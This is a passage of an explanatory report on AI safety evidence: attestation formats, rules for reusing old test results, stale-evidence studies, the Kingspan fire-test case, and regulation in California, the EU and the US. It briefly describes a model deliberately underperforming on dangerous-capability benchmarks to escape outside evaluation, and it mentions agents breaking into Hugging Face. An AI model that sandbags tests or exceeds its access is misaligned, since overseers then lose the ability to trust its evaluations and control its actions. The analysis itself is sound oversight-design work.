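These formats were originally meant to reveal tampering between the programmer and the customer. An in-toto record can show that each expected step took place and which files it produced. SLSA, a related scheme, grades how far a customer can trust the record of how a program was built. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies these formats to AI with a gate that checks a model's files before release and allows, quarantines or blocks them. The gate checks signatures and build records when they are present, so unless its policy also blocks files without records, a company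 with bad evidence would do better to send none. Kainan and Hershman's design treats a missing record as a failure.

Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a record for code that an AI agent writes. A programmer who saves a change leaves a name and a list of edited lines, so others can ask about it later, but nobody can question an agent after its session ends. The record would link the change to the agent's session logs and name the tools it used, the person responsible and any human reviewer. The logs can note both the model requested and the model that actually answered. Kainan and Hershman describe the design but don't report any use of it.

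### Extending a format for security controls

The same AI system may have to satisfy European, American and international frameworks that describe similar duties in different words. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, from April 2026, tries to solve this with OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. NIST, the US standards agency, developed OSCAL for security controls, and the US government requires OSCAL for the cloud services it authorises. OSCAL files can hold a list of controls, a plan for assessing them, the results, and the repairs needed after a failure. One file can link a control to several frameworks.

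*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* adds 16 properties that a company can attach to each control:

| Purpose | Properties |
|---|---|
| Define the check | Metric; comparison, such as "at least"; threshold; whether people or software evaluate it |
| Set its scope | System, dataset or model; stage of the system's life; single run or period of time |
| Respond to failure | Severity; whether to log the failure, give a warning or stop the work |
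| Explain why it exists | Labels for the risk, its treatment, the organisation's policy and its objective |
| Defend the threshold | Source of the number; rule for accepting the remaining risk; record of who was consulted |

The refusal record gives a limit of 1% but not the reason 1% is low enough, which a hospital would also want to know. The last row covers that reason.

The researchers tested the format on two systems. The first was a credit-scoring model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. Their software ran five checks during training and saved the results in the OSCAL format. Four checks passed. The model's data failed the age-bias check, which required the worst-off age group's rate of favourable outcomes to be more than half the best-off group's. The actual ratio was 0.286. The software automatically opened a repair task and linked it to the failed check. The researchers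 corrected for gender bias but left the age problem for a later round.

A correctly formatted record can report a pass that depends on an unexplained calculation. The gender check passed with a ratio of 0.818, just over the minimum of 0.80. But the paper also gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and their ratio is 0.787, which would have failed. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

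The second system was a published model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in whole-body CT scans. It represents the common case where a hospital uses someone else's model but still has to produce its own evidence. The software recorded digests of the model's weights, listed the main software library and 47 others it depends on, and produced 37 results for patients of different ages and genders. The paper doesn't give the accuracy scores, so this test shows only that the format can hold such results.

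The researchers haven't tried the format on language models, and their software doesn't monitor systems after release. OSCAL programs ignore properties they don't recognise, so old programs can open the new files but would ignore the threshold. The hospital therefore has to check that its software recognises all the properties it relies on. The paper's lead author founded the company that develops the software, though anyone can inspect the code.

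### Tying a public summary to a confidential report

The testing firm can't publish its requests or the company's secret instructions, but a regulator may need to see both. The public record and the confidential report can still be tied together:

1. The firm finishes the full report and computes its digest.
2. It puts the digest in the public record and signs the record.
3. It gives the full report to the regulator in confidence.
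4. The regulator computes the digest of its copy and compares it with the public one.

If the digests match, the regulator knows it has the report the public record refers to. If the company later shows a court a more flattering version, its digest won't match. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes the same link for its certificates, which would contain a digest of the complete audit file.

The firm could also compute a separate digest for each section. An insurer could then receive only the section on cyberattacks and confirm that it came from the full report. The firm would need to add random characters to short sections before computing their digests. Otherwise, if a section contained only "passed" or "failed", a rival could compute the digest of each word and see which matched.

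A matching digest doesn't show that the summary is fair. METR judged that Anthropic's public report in August 2026 understated an acceleration that the private version made clearer, and a digest linking the two would still have matched. Someone who has read both versions needs to sign a statement that the summary is accurate.

SLSA's *Verification Summary* provides a format for this kind of delegation. A verifier checks a program and its confidential records against a policy, then signs a short public statement of the result. A customer such as the hospital can accept the result without seeing the records, but must trust the verifier's judgement. The format also lets a software maker keep secret a supplier's name, or the fact that a release fixes a security flaw that attackers haven't discovered.

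Public digests can also stop an organisation from changing the rules after seeing the results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a government agency that uses AI to help assess grant applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a public list of digests for the approved model, marking scheme, prompt and software, and enters the list in a transparency log. An outside verifier compares this list with a signed report from sealed hardware on what ran. Applicants never see the model, but the agency can't quietly change the marking scheme once the applications arrive.

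### When an old result still counts

Suppose the company releases Agent 4.2. Repeating every check would be safest, but it would waste money if the only change were the colour of a button. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, from October 2026, defines when an old record is valid for a new version. All six of these conditions have to hold:

1. Someone authorised to sign for this check signed the record.
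2. The rules for the check are the same, including which inputs it depends on, how long a result lasts and who may sign it.
3. The system's intended use, setting and level of risk are the same.
4. Every input that the check depends on has the same digest as before.
5. The record hasn't expired.
6. The result was a pass.

If Agent 4.2 only adds a new button, the refusal result carries over. If the company changes the safety filter, the fourth condition fails and the company has to repeat the test. If the hospital lets patients use the agent, the third condition fails, even though the agent hasn't changed.

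These conditions don't quite guarantee that reusing old results leads to the same decision as repeating every check. That guarantee requires a complete list of inputs. The company has to identify each input by its digest or have a written rule for which differences don't matter. The check has to give the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, and the software that approves releases has to enforce all the conditions.

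Checks on language models often give different results for the same inputs. An agent that complies with 0.5% of harmful requests will usually fail the 299-request test, so if it passed in December, it would probably fail in January even though nothing had changed. The study allows for random checks if old and new results follow the same statistical rule. But the company could keep using a lucky pass for as long as the digests matched, so the expiry date matters even when the agent stays the same.

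### Three ways to check a release

The study separates two jobs that companies often combine. A planner selects which checks to repeat after a change, and a gate determines whether the new version can be released. The researchers built a gate that enforces the six conditions without relying on the planner. They used nine kinds of faulty or manipulated evidence to compare it with a gate that relies on the planner and one that checks little more than signatures.

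| What goes wrong | Gate that trusts the planner | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a check it should repeat | Missed | Missed | Stopped |
| Evidence comes from a different deployment | Missed | Missed | Stopped |
| Someone edits a failing result after signing | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| The model's developers sign their own pass | Missed | Missed | Stopped |
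| The evidence has expired | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
| The policy changes before release | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| A high-risk system claims to be low-risk | Missed | Missed | Stopped |
| Nobody ran a required check | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| An input is missing from the check's list | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The full gate stopped eight of the nine, the signature-only gate stopped three, and the gate that trusted the planner stopped one. The signature-only gate accepted the developers' own pass because their signature was genuine. No gate could catch the missing input, where someone had changed how a fairness test defined its groups. The definition wasn't on the test's list of inputs, so every digest still matched.

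The researchers wrote both the gate and the nine scenarios, so the score doesn't predict how often the gate would stop a real attacker. They also assumed that authorised signers report honestly and that nobody steals their keys. The gate can check 1,000 records in about 45 milliseconds on a laptop, so speed isn't an obstacle.

### How often the list is incomplete

To find out how common missing inputs are, the researchers studied 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that divides a data project into stages, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. DVC reruns a stage only when one of its listed inputs changes. Across 38,083 saved changes, the researchers compared DVC's rerun decisions with the code and settings that each stage actually used.

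Reusing results according to the lists avoided 83.4% of stage runs. But in 3.3% of changes, DVC would have reused at least one result after its code or settings had changed. This stale reuse affected 31% of the projects at least once. Evaluation stages produce the results that a safety record would contain, and 4.9% of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused were stale, compared with 1.7–2.8% for other stages.

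Many stale results would have come out the same if rerun. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and confirmed a missing input in 36, but the change had plausibly altered the result in only 14. These figures suggest that about 1.2% of all changes led to the reuse of a result that was plausibly wrong. In one project, someone had rewritten the instructions for the AI agents being tested, and DVC would have kept the old scores.

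The proposed fix is to have software trace which other files a stage's code loads and add them to the list. This cut stale reuse from 3.3% of changes to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of stage runs. Those figures don't count changes to the surrounding software, such as a new version of a library. The picture is less reassuring when they are included:

| Rule | Stage runs avoided | Stale reuse, code and settings only | Stale reuse, including surrounding software |
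|---|---|---|---|
| Use the declared list | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add the code that each stage loads | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also repeat Python stages when the surrounding software changes | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Repeat everything after any change that no list covers | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The third rule looks like the best tradeoff for safety evidence, since it still avoids almost three quarters of the work. A new library version often makes no difference, but nobody can tell that from the list alone.

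One of the 714 projects is the model that estimates home values for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its maintainers corrected an evaluation script that had set 1 as the maximum estimated value instead of the minimum. The script helps produce statistics on whether the county values homes evenly and fairly. But it wasn't on the evaluation stage's list of inputs, so DVC would have reused the old statistics after the fix. The researchers found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 changes before August 2024, when the maintainers added the scripts to the lists, and in none of the next 141.

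We can't infer from these projects how often large AI developers reuse stale results. Many are student or personal projects, the typical one has only four stages and 23 recorded changes, and a recorded change isn't the same as a release. Large developers might keep better lists, or their systems might be so complicated that their lists are worse. Their evidence can also depend on things that tracing code won't find. For example, if the testing firm uses another company's AI model to mark replies, that company could update the model without changing any file in the firm's project.

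The researchers also tried to repeat some of the affected stages to see whether the results changed. Only three of the 40 attempts gave usable comparisons, and one of those showed a different result. Most of the other attempts failed because of missing files, missing software or errors in the code, so a public record of how to produce a result is often not enough to reproduce it.

### Spot checks for missing inputs

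A company can look for missing inputs by repeating a random fraction *ρ* of the checks that it thinks it can safely reuse. If a missing input affects a check in *n* releases, the probability that no spot check catches the problem is (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ. With 10% spot checks and 20 releases, that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Catching the problem takes ten releases on average, so a company that updates its agent weekly could rely on a stale result for over two months.

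The formula assumes that a repeat always reveals the problem. If the change alters the result only 35% of the time, as in the researchers' sample of 40 cases, each release has a 3.5% chance of exposing the missing input. The missing input then has about a 49% chance of going undetected over 20 releases.

Spot checks did even less to reduce stale reuse in the replay of the 714 projects, because new missing inputs kept appearing. Repeating 10% of reused stages and fixing each missing input when it was found removed only 22% of stale reuse, even assuming that a repeat always reveals the problem. Tracing all of a project's code after the first missing input was found removed 55%, and tracing it from the beginning removed 87%. Spot checks are therefore more useful for detecting that the lists are unreliable than for repairing them one entry at a time.

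### An old fire test for a changed product

The building industry has an example of stale evidence. In May 2005, a wall system that included K15, an insulation board made by Kingspan, passed a large-scale fire test. In September 2006, Kingspan changed the board's chemical composition and manufacturing process and added small holes to its foil covering. It kept using the 2005 test to sell the new board. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), on the London tower fire of June 2017, found that this was deliberate.

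Kingspan had reason to expect that the changes mattered. In July 2005 the foil's maker warned that holes would significantly affect how the board behaved in a fire, because they could let burning gases escape. Kingspan's own tests from April 2008 found that the new board caught fire faster than the old one. A wall system with the new board had no classification under the fire-test criteria until June 2015. Kingspan withdrew the old reports only in October 2020, after the Inquiry investigated them.

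Kingspan's technical director told the Inquiry that relying on the old tests had been a mistake. Kingspan accepts on its website that it should have repeated the 2005 test with the new board. Little K15 was used on Grenfell Tower, where the fire spread so fast mainly because of the plastic-filled aluminium panels on the outside. But Arconic, which made those panels, had a similar problem. In 2006 its UK sales representative warned colleagues that a 1997 fire certificate didn't apply to the panels they were selling.

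Kingspan also had something like a gate that relied on the planner's word. Its internal procedure for changing a product included a section on fire testing, which a manager signed off in February 2008. He later explained that a signature meant only that the work was "in hand". When he signed, the new board had been on sale for more than a year, and the company was still testing it.

A condition like the study's fourth, which compares the tested product with the one on sale, would have ruled out the 2005 result. But a foam board has no digest, so a laboratory has to rely on the maker to supply the right board. In 2014 Kingspan sent a laboratory trial versions of K15 that it wasn't selling. Before one of these tests, an employee arranged for the labels marked "trial" to be removed, and the laboratory's report didn't mention that the board was a trial version. Software is easier to identify,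 but the customer still has to make the comparison. Kingspan was reluctant to send out its test report, and the Inquiry found that customers sometimes took its word.

### Expiry, retesting, monitoring and revocation

The company and the hospital need to agree on what ends a record's validity, apart from any retesting that the law requires. The simplest rule is an expiry date, which works even if nobody notices that something has changed. It also covers changes outside the system, such as when attackers discover a new way to trick the agent while every digest stays the same. Expiry can also threaten a supplier's business. When one of K15's certificates lapsed in 2012, a Kingspan employee called it a "major headache and potentially a lot of lost work".

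An expiry date alone is not enough for an agent that changes every week, since a six-month record would cover 26 versions. The hospital could require a new test whenever a digest changes, but a short test will often fail a good agent by chance. An agent that complies with one harmful request in 1,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, would fail the 299-request test about one week in four. A test of 628 requests that allows two failures supports the same claim, and this agent would fail it about one week in 40. Frequent retesting therefore needs larger tests, or the company will be tempted to ignore the failures.

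Companies can also monitor a system continuously. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that AI assurance should follow cybersecurity, which moved from occasional checklists to constantly monitoring whether protections work. They reviewed 13 frameworks for auditing AI and found that they still relied on documents and lacked the automation needed for agents. Their own framework marks each piece of evidence as a success or a failure and combines the results for a system, a company or a group of organisations. They tried it by applying the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

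Reducing evidence to success or failure makes it easy to combine but loses detail. An agent with no failures in 299 requests and one with none in 300,000 would both count as successes. Monitoring also mostly catches problems after they begin, so it can't replace testing for rare disasters.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a mixture. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture, and carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. Software would continuously watch things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour and settings. For the hospital's evidence, the mixture could look like this:

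| Evidence | What could make it out of date | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refused all 299 requests | A new version or a new kind of attack | Retest when a digest changes, and at least every six months |
| The agent has no route to patient records | Someone reconfigures the network | Check the network continuously |
| Staff review alerts within an hour | Staff become busier or less careful | Monitor response times and interview staff each year |
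| A formal proof that no reply skips the filter | Changes to the code or the specification | Keep the proof while both digests match |
| An audit of the whole company | New managers, a reorganisation or a serious incident | Repeat each year and after major events |

Sometimes a record has to end early, for example because someone discovers that the testing firm marked the replies wrongly. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes letting the issuer suspend or revoke a certificate after an incident, a change in the system's behaviour or a change in the law. The issuer would publish the decision in the same kind of log it uses for certificates, so that insurers, regulators and users all see the same status.

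After a record is revoked, the hospital's copy would still pass a signature check, so the hospital has to look up the record's current status each time it relies on it. If the connection to the log fails, the hospital must either stop using the agent or risk relying on a withdrawn record. Alternatively, the firm could issue records that last one day and renew them automatically. A record would then expire if the firm stopped renewing it, but a fault in the firm's computers could halt the hospital's work.

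Who can revoke a record also matters, because a developer that signs its own evidence has little reason to withdraw it while customers are still buying. Kingspan's old fire reports stayed in use for 14 years after the product changed. An independent issuer or a regulator would need the power to withdraw the record and a way to learn about problems the developer would rather not disclose.

Withdrawing one record may also undermine others. After one of the 2014 trial tests failed, Kingspan still obtained a report of the test, which people used in many paper assessments of other walls. Nobody could easily have traced all of those assessments. If the hospital's safety case contains the digest of the refusal record, its software can flag every argument that depends on the record for review on the day the firm withdraws it.

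## Using the evidence with regulators

The coding agent's developer now has test records, an auditor's report and perhaps a few formal proofs. It might offer them to a regulator in the hope of gaining permission to sell, lighter duties, less repeated work for other authorities, or some protection if a customer sues. Few laws grant any of these benefits yet.

| What the developer wants | California | European Union | US federal government |
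|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | No gain, because the state does not require an audit before release | Evidence is compulsory for high-risk systems, for most of them from 2 December 2027 | No gain |
| Lighter duties | None | Some developers can avoid an outside assessor | None |
| Less repetition | Possible, under rules due by 1 May 2027 | One assessment serves all 27 member countries | Only for the security of cloud services |
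| Protection in court | A court can take an audit into account | Compliance does not block a claim, but non-compliance helps the claimant | None |

### What California already requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days.

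The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the design as trusting companies to choose their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The law is stronger on disclosure than on verification. For example, a company can meet the reporting duty by stating that outside evaluators took no part.

SB 53 allows for portable evidence only in incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document as equivalent to California's incident reporting rules, and developers can then follow the federal rules instead. This option does not cover risk assessments.

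### Registered auditors and verification organisations

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check evidence of AI safety. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an audit of whether they do so would probably be covered. A test of how often the coding agent refuses malware requests might not be, unless a state law depended on the result.

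The text of the law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), lists what an audit report must contain. If the company's framework promises that staff review every alert within an hour, the report could look like this:

| Required content | What the auditor could write |
|---|---|
| Scope and objectives | Whether staff reviewed alerts within an hour from January to June 2029 |
| Results and the documents behind them | Staff reviewed 57 of 59 sampled alerts in time; the sample and log extracts are attached |
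| A remedy for each deficiency, if appropriate | Alert a second reviewer after 40 minutes |
| Whether the company followed its own safety rules | Yes, except for the two late reviews |
| Limitations, including gaps in evidence or access | The company withheld staff messages; the auditor did not test whether the system flags all suspicious activity |
| A signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law | Signature, 14 July 2029 |

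The limitations entry is especially useful to a later reader. METR volunteered a similar list when it assessed Anthropic, and AB 1405 would make every registered auditor provide one. But the list has no entry for a digest of the system, a pass mark fixed in advance or an expiry date, so a reader in 2030 might not be able to tell whether the report still applied.

The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require the company to show it to anyone else. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and the state can obtain information if it investigates a complaint about an auditor. A hospital has no legal right to see the report, so it would have to make seeing it a condition of buying the agent.

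The law also limits conflicts of interest. Auditors can't assess systems they designed, and nobody can audit work they were responsible for at the company during the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law's ban on negotiating for or accepting such a job applies to individual auditors only while they are working on the audit.

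SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) after considering their expertise, methods and independence. The company being assessed can pay an IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency can suspend or end a designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping or weak cybersecurity.

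### What a California audit is worth in court

Developers do not have to hire an IVO, so legal protection was meant to be the main incentive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how much of that protection the legislature removed. An early version of the bill would have given a developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if its system held a certificate when someone was injured. If the coding agent deleted a hospital's files and the hospital sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had been careful, and the hospital would have had to prove otherwise.

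Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone performed an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The hospital's lawyers can cite the audit too. If the auditor warned that the agent could delete files and the developer released it anyway, the report might help the hospital more than the developer. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning of this wording is unclear, but courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

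The clause covers only audits that follow a standard identified under the new law. The agency has not yet published its criteria, so a developer that commissions an audit today can't be sure the audit will qualify.

The change is defensible because a presumption of care would have benefited any developer with a certificate, even one from a lenient issuer, before anyone knew how good the issuers were. A court that weighs the audit can consider how much access the auditor had and whether the agent had changed since. The drawback is that a developer can't know in advance how much weight a court will give its $1 million audit.

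### Reusing an earlier audit in California

SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplicated work where practicable. A report prepared for "substantially similar requirements" can be reused if it meets the requirements of the relevant section. Mondaq's summary describes this as a significant saving for organisations with audits under frameworks such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, but adds that reuse "requires a gap analysis", which means comparing the old report with the new rules and filling in what is missing.

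Someone would have to compare the existing evidence with the law's requirements, although the law doesn't use the phrase "gap analysis." For example, a SOC 2 report from the coding agent's developer may cover who can log in to the company's servers but not how staff respond to alerts. The developer would then need new evidence only for the alert response.

The saving may be smaller than the law firm suggests. The reuse clause covers the section on how auditors apply to become IVOs and how the state selects them. SB 813 doesn't require developers to be audited, so they have no audit duty under it that an old report could satisfy. An audit firm applying for IVO status has the clearest claim to reuse. Developers will benefit if the agency takes the same approach to standards for their audits, or if a later law makes audits compulsory.

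### The executive order and the November recommendations

On 18 September Newsom signed an order to speed up both laws. Mondaq's summary gives two dates for the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) supports the later date.

| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
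| Open the registry of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Forbid unregistered auditors to do covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on four stronger measures: placing IVOs inside large developers, having them verify the documents that SB 53 requires, creating a "kill switch" for frontier models, and requiring developers to report incidents in which they lose control of a model.

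The agency delivered its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on time. The order had suggested that IVOs decide which standards were adequate, but the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces that the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Regulators would then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report.

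The report also covers who should choose the auditor. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. They also want to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI research.

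To order an emergency shutdown, the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. A developer with good records could use them to show that the danger had passed, and the state would then have to withdraw the order.

None of this is law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

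### Conformity assessment in the European Union

In the EU, developers need evidence to sell some AI systems. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the developer has to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements.

Suppose the company adapts its agent to rank job applicants. It would have to:

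1. Set up a quality management system and write technical documentation covering the system's data, accuracy, security and human oversight.
2. Check both against the Act's requirements.
3. Sign a declaration of conformity and keep it with the documentation for ten years.
4. Put the CE mark on the system and register it in an EU database.

With this declaration, the company could sell the system in all 27 EU member countries without a new assessment in each. That makes the declaration very portable, but it is based on the company's assessment of itself. A national authority can ask for the documentation later. Until it does, a buyer is relying on the company's word, backed by the threat of penalties.

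The developer of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, can do its own assessment if it fully applies harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the EU then cites in its Official Journal. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has authorised. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for those products, which often involves a notified body.

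Harmonised standards also carry a presumption of conformity. If a company follows a harmonised standard that covers the Act's accuracy requirement, authorities must presume that its system meets that requirement unless they have evidence against it. The presumption covers only what the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not an EU harmonised standard.

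The delay in the standards was a major reason the EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Without the standards, each developer would have had to work out for itself what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means for ranking job applicants, and each national authority could have disagreed.

### When a modified system needs a new assessment

A developer has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The EU's test depends on the effects of the change, so it is less strict than the previous section's test for reusing old evidence, which ruled out an old result after any change to a listed input.

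If the company corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions, the old assessment still applies, although the digest of the instructions changes. If it starts using the agent to decide whom to dismiss as well as whom to hire, it needs a new assessment, even if every digest stays the same. Changes in between are harder to classify. A new version of the underlying model could alter how the agent ranks older applicants, and the company wouldn't know without testing it. The developer is the first to judge whether a change is minor, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that it is.

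The Act lets developers plan ahead for systems that keep learning after sale. The company could state in its original documentation that it will retrain the ranking system each month on new applications, and set limits on how much its results may change. Retraining within those limits doesn't count as a substantial modification. The evidence then covers a range of future versions, which suits AI better than a certificate for a single version.

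Notified-body certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years. A system that changes weekly would go through about 208 versions in that time, so the rule on modifications matters far more than the expiry date.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, treats missing evidence more harshly than California's new law does. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The company can try to rebut either presumption, but a developer that ran no tests will have little evidence to use, and even complete records don't guarantee that it will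 avoid liability.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the coding agent. The most powerful models count as having "systemic risk", and their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Until harmonised standards exist, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

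Companies that sign the Code face somewhat less supervision. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while companies that rely on other methods must explain them and may receive more requests for information.

Under the safety chapter, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report when it releases a model. The report describes the model, explains why its risks are acceptable, and documents how the developer identified, tested and reduced them. It also includes reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none. The public might see only a summary.

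The Code also sets out when evidence about one model can reduce the work on another. The developer first needs a "safe reference model" whose risks it has good reason to consider acceptable. If that model came out after the Code, it must have been through the full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models. The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets all these conditions:

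- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

A new model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, and the developer can skip some regular updates to its Model Report. This suits a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the developer has already examined thoroughly.

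The benchmark condition is the most vulnerable to evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately does badly would look weaker than its predecessor, and so would be more likely to be exempted from outside evaluation. The condition on known differences offers some protection, but only if the developer has looked for such differences. Requiring outside checks of a random fraction of exempted models would help, much like the spot checks for missing inputs.

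Under the Commission's guidelines, another company that adapts the model generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it can add to the original documentation instead of starting again.

### What Washington would accept

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that ensures the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

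Of the accord's layers, only the external auditor would produce evidence from outside the company. But the accord does not specify who chooses the auditor, which standards apply or who can read the results, and it sets no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026, Axios) described its terms as "police yourselves".

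The accord still seems to have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements with outside evaluators support its commitments under the accord. Political pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face may have mattered more. Under the accord, a company could also meet the same commitment by hiring an undemanding auditor for a week.

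Anthropic has circulated a draft federal law in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore offer a report from almost any evaluator, and the government would have to find the evidence against the model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. By contrast, California's November recommendations would have the state license evaluators and receive their full findings.

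### How often agencies reused FedRAMP evidence

Regulators have tried to reuse technical evidence before. The US government set up FedRAMP in 2011 because federal agencies were each assessing the security of the same cloud services. An independent assessor now examines a service against a common list of controls, and an agency reviews the results and authorises the service. Other agencies can then use the same evidence to make their own decisions.

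In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 24 large agencies had increased their authorisations through FedRAMP from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in June 2019. FedRAMP had approved fewer than 200 services by then, so the average service had more than four of these agencies as customers. Agencies were reusing evidence on a scale that no AI safety record has come close to.

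But 15 of the 24 agencies reported that they sometimes used cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation. One was using 90 such services, and the other 14 were using 157 between them. These agencies all belonged to the same government and had to follow the same rules, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that EU regulators will accept evidence filed in California.

This is partly because an official at each agency still has to sign for the risk. The agency pays if the official repeats the assessment, but the official takes the blame if they trust another agency's file and something goes wrong. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring that a FedRAMP assessment be presumed adequate for other agencies. In 2024 the White House budget office said an agency could reject one if it could show it needed further requirements or if the file was substantially deficient.

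AI evidence would need a similar rule. A regulator who accepts an outside record takes on the risk of being wrong and gets little credit for the money saved. Requiring regulators to give reasons for rejecting a valid record would reverse that incentive, but it would be dangerous before the records are reliable enough to accept by default.

### Why countries narrowed Common Criteria recognition

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under an arrangement that began in 1998, a laboratory evaluates a product in one country, that country's certification body issues a certificate, and the other members recognise it. More than 30 countries take part. Other members don't have to approve the certificate again, so there is no count of reuse like FedRAMP's.

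Evaluators assigned products a level from 1 to 7. Like the AI Assurance Levels, the number showed how thoroughly they had examined the product, not how secure it was. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002, but the requirements it was evaluated against assumed a well-managed group of users who weren't hostile. The certificate was accurate and recognised abroad, but a bank could learn very little from it about what would happen if criminals attacked its computers.

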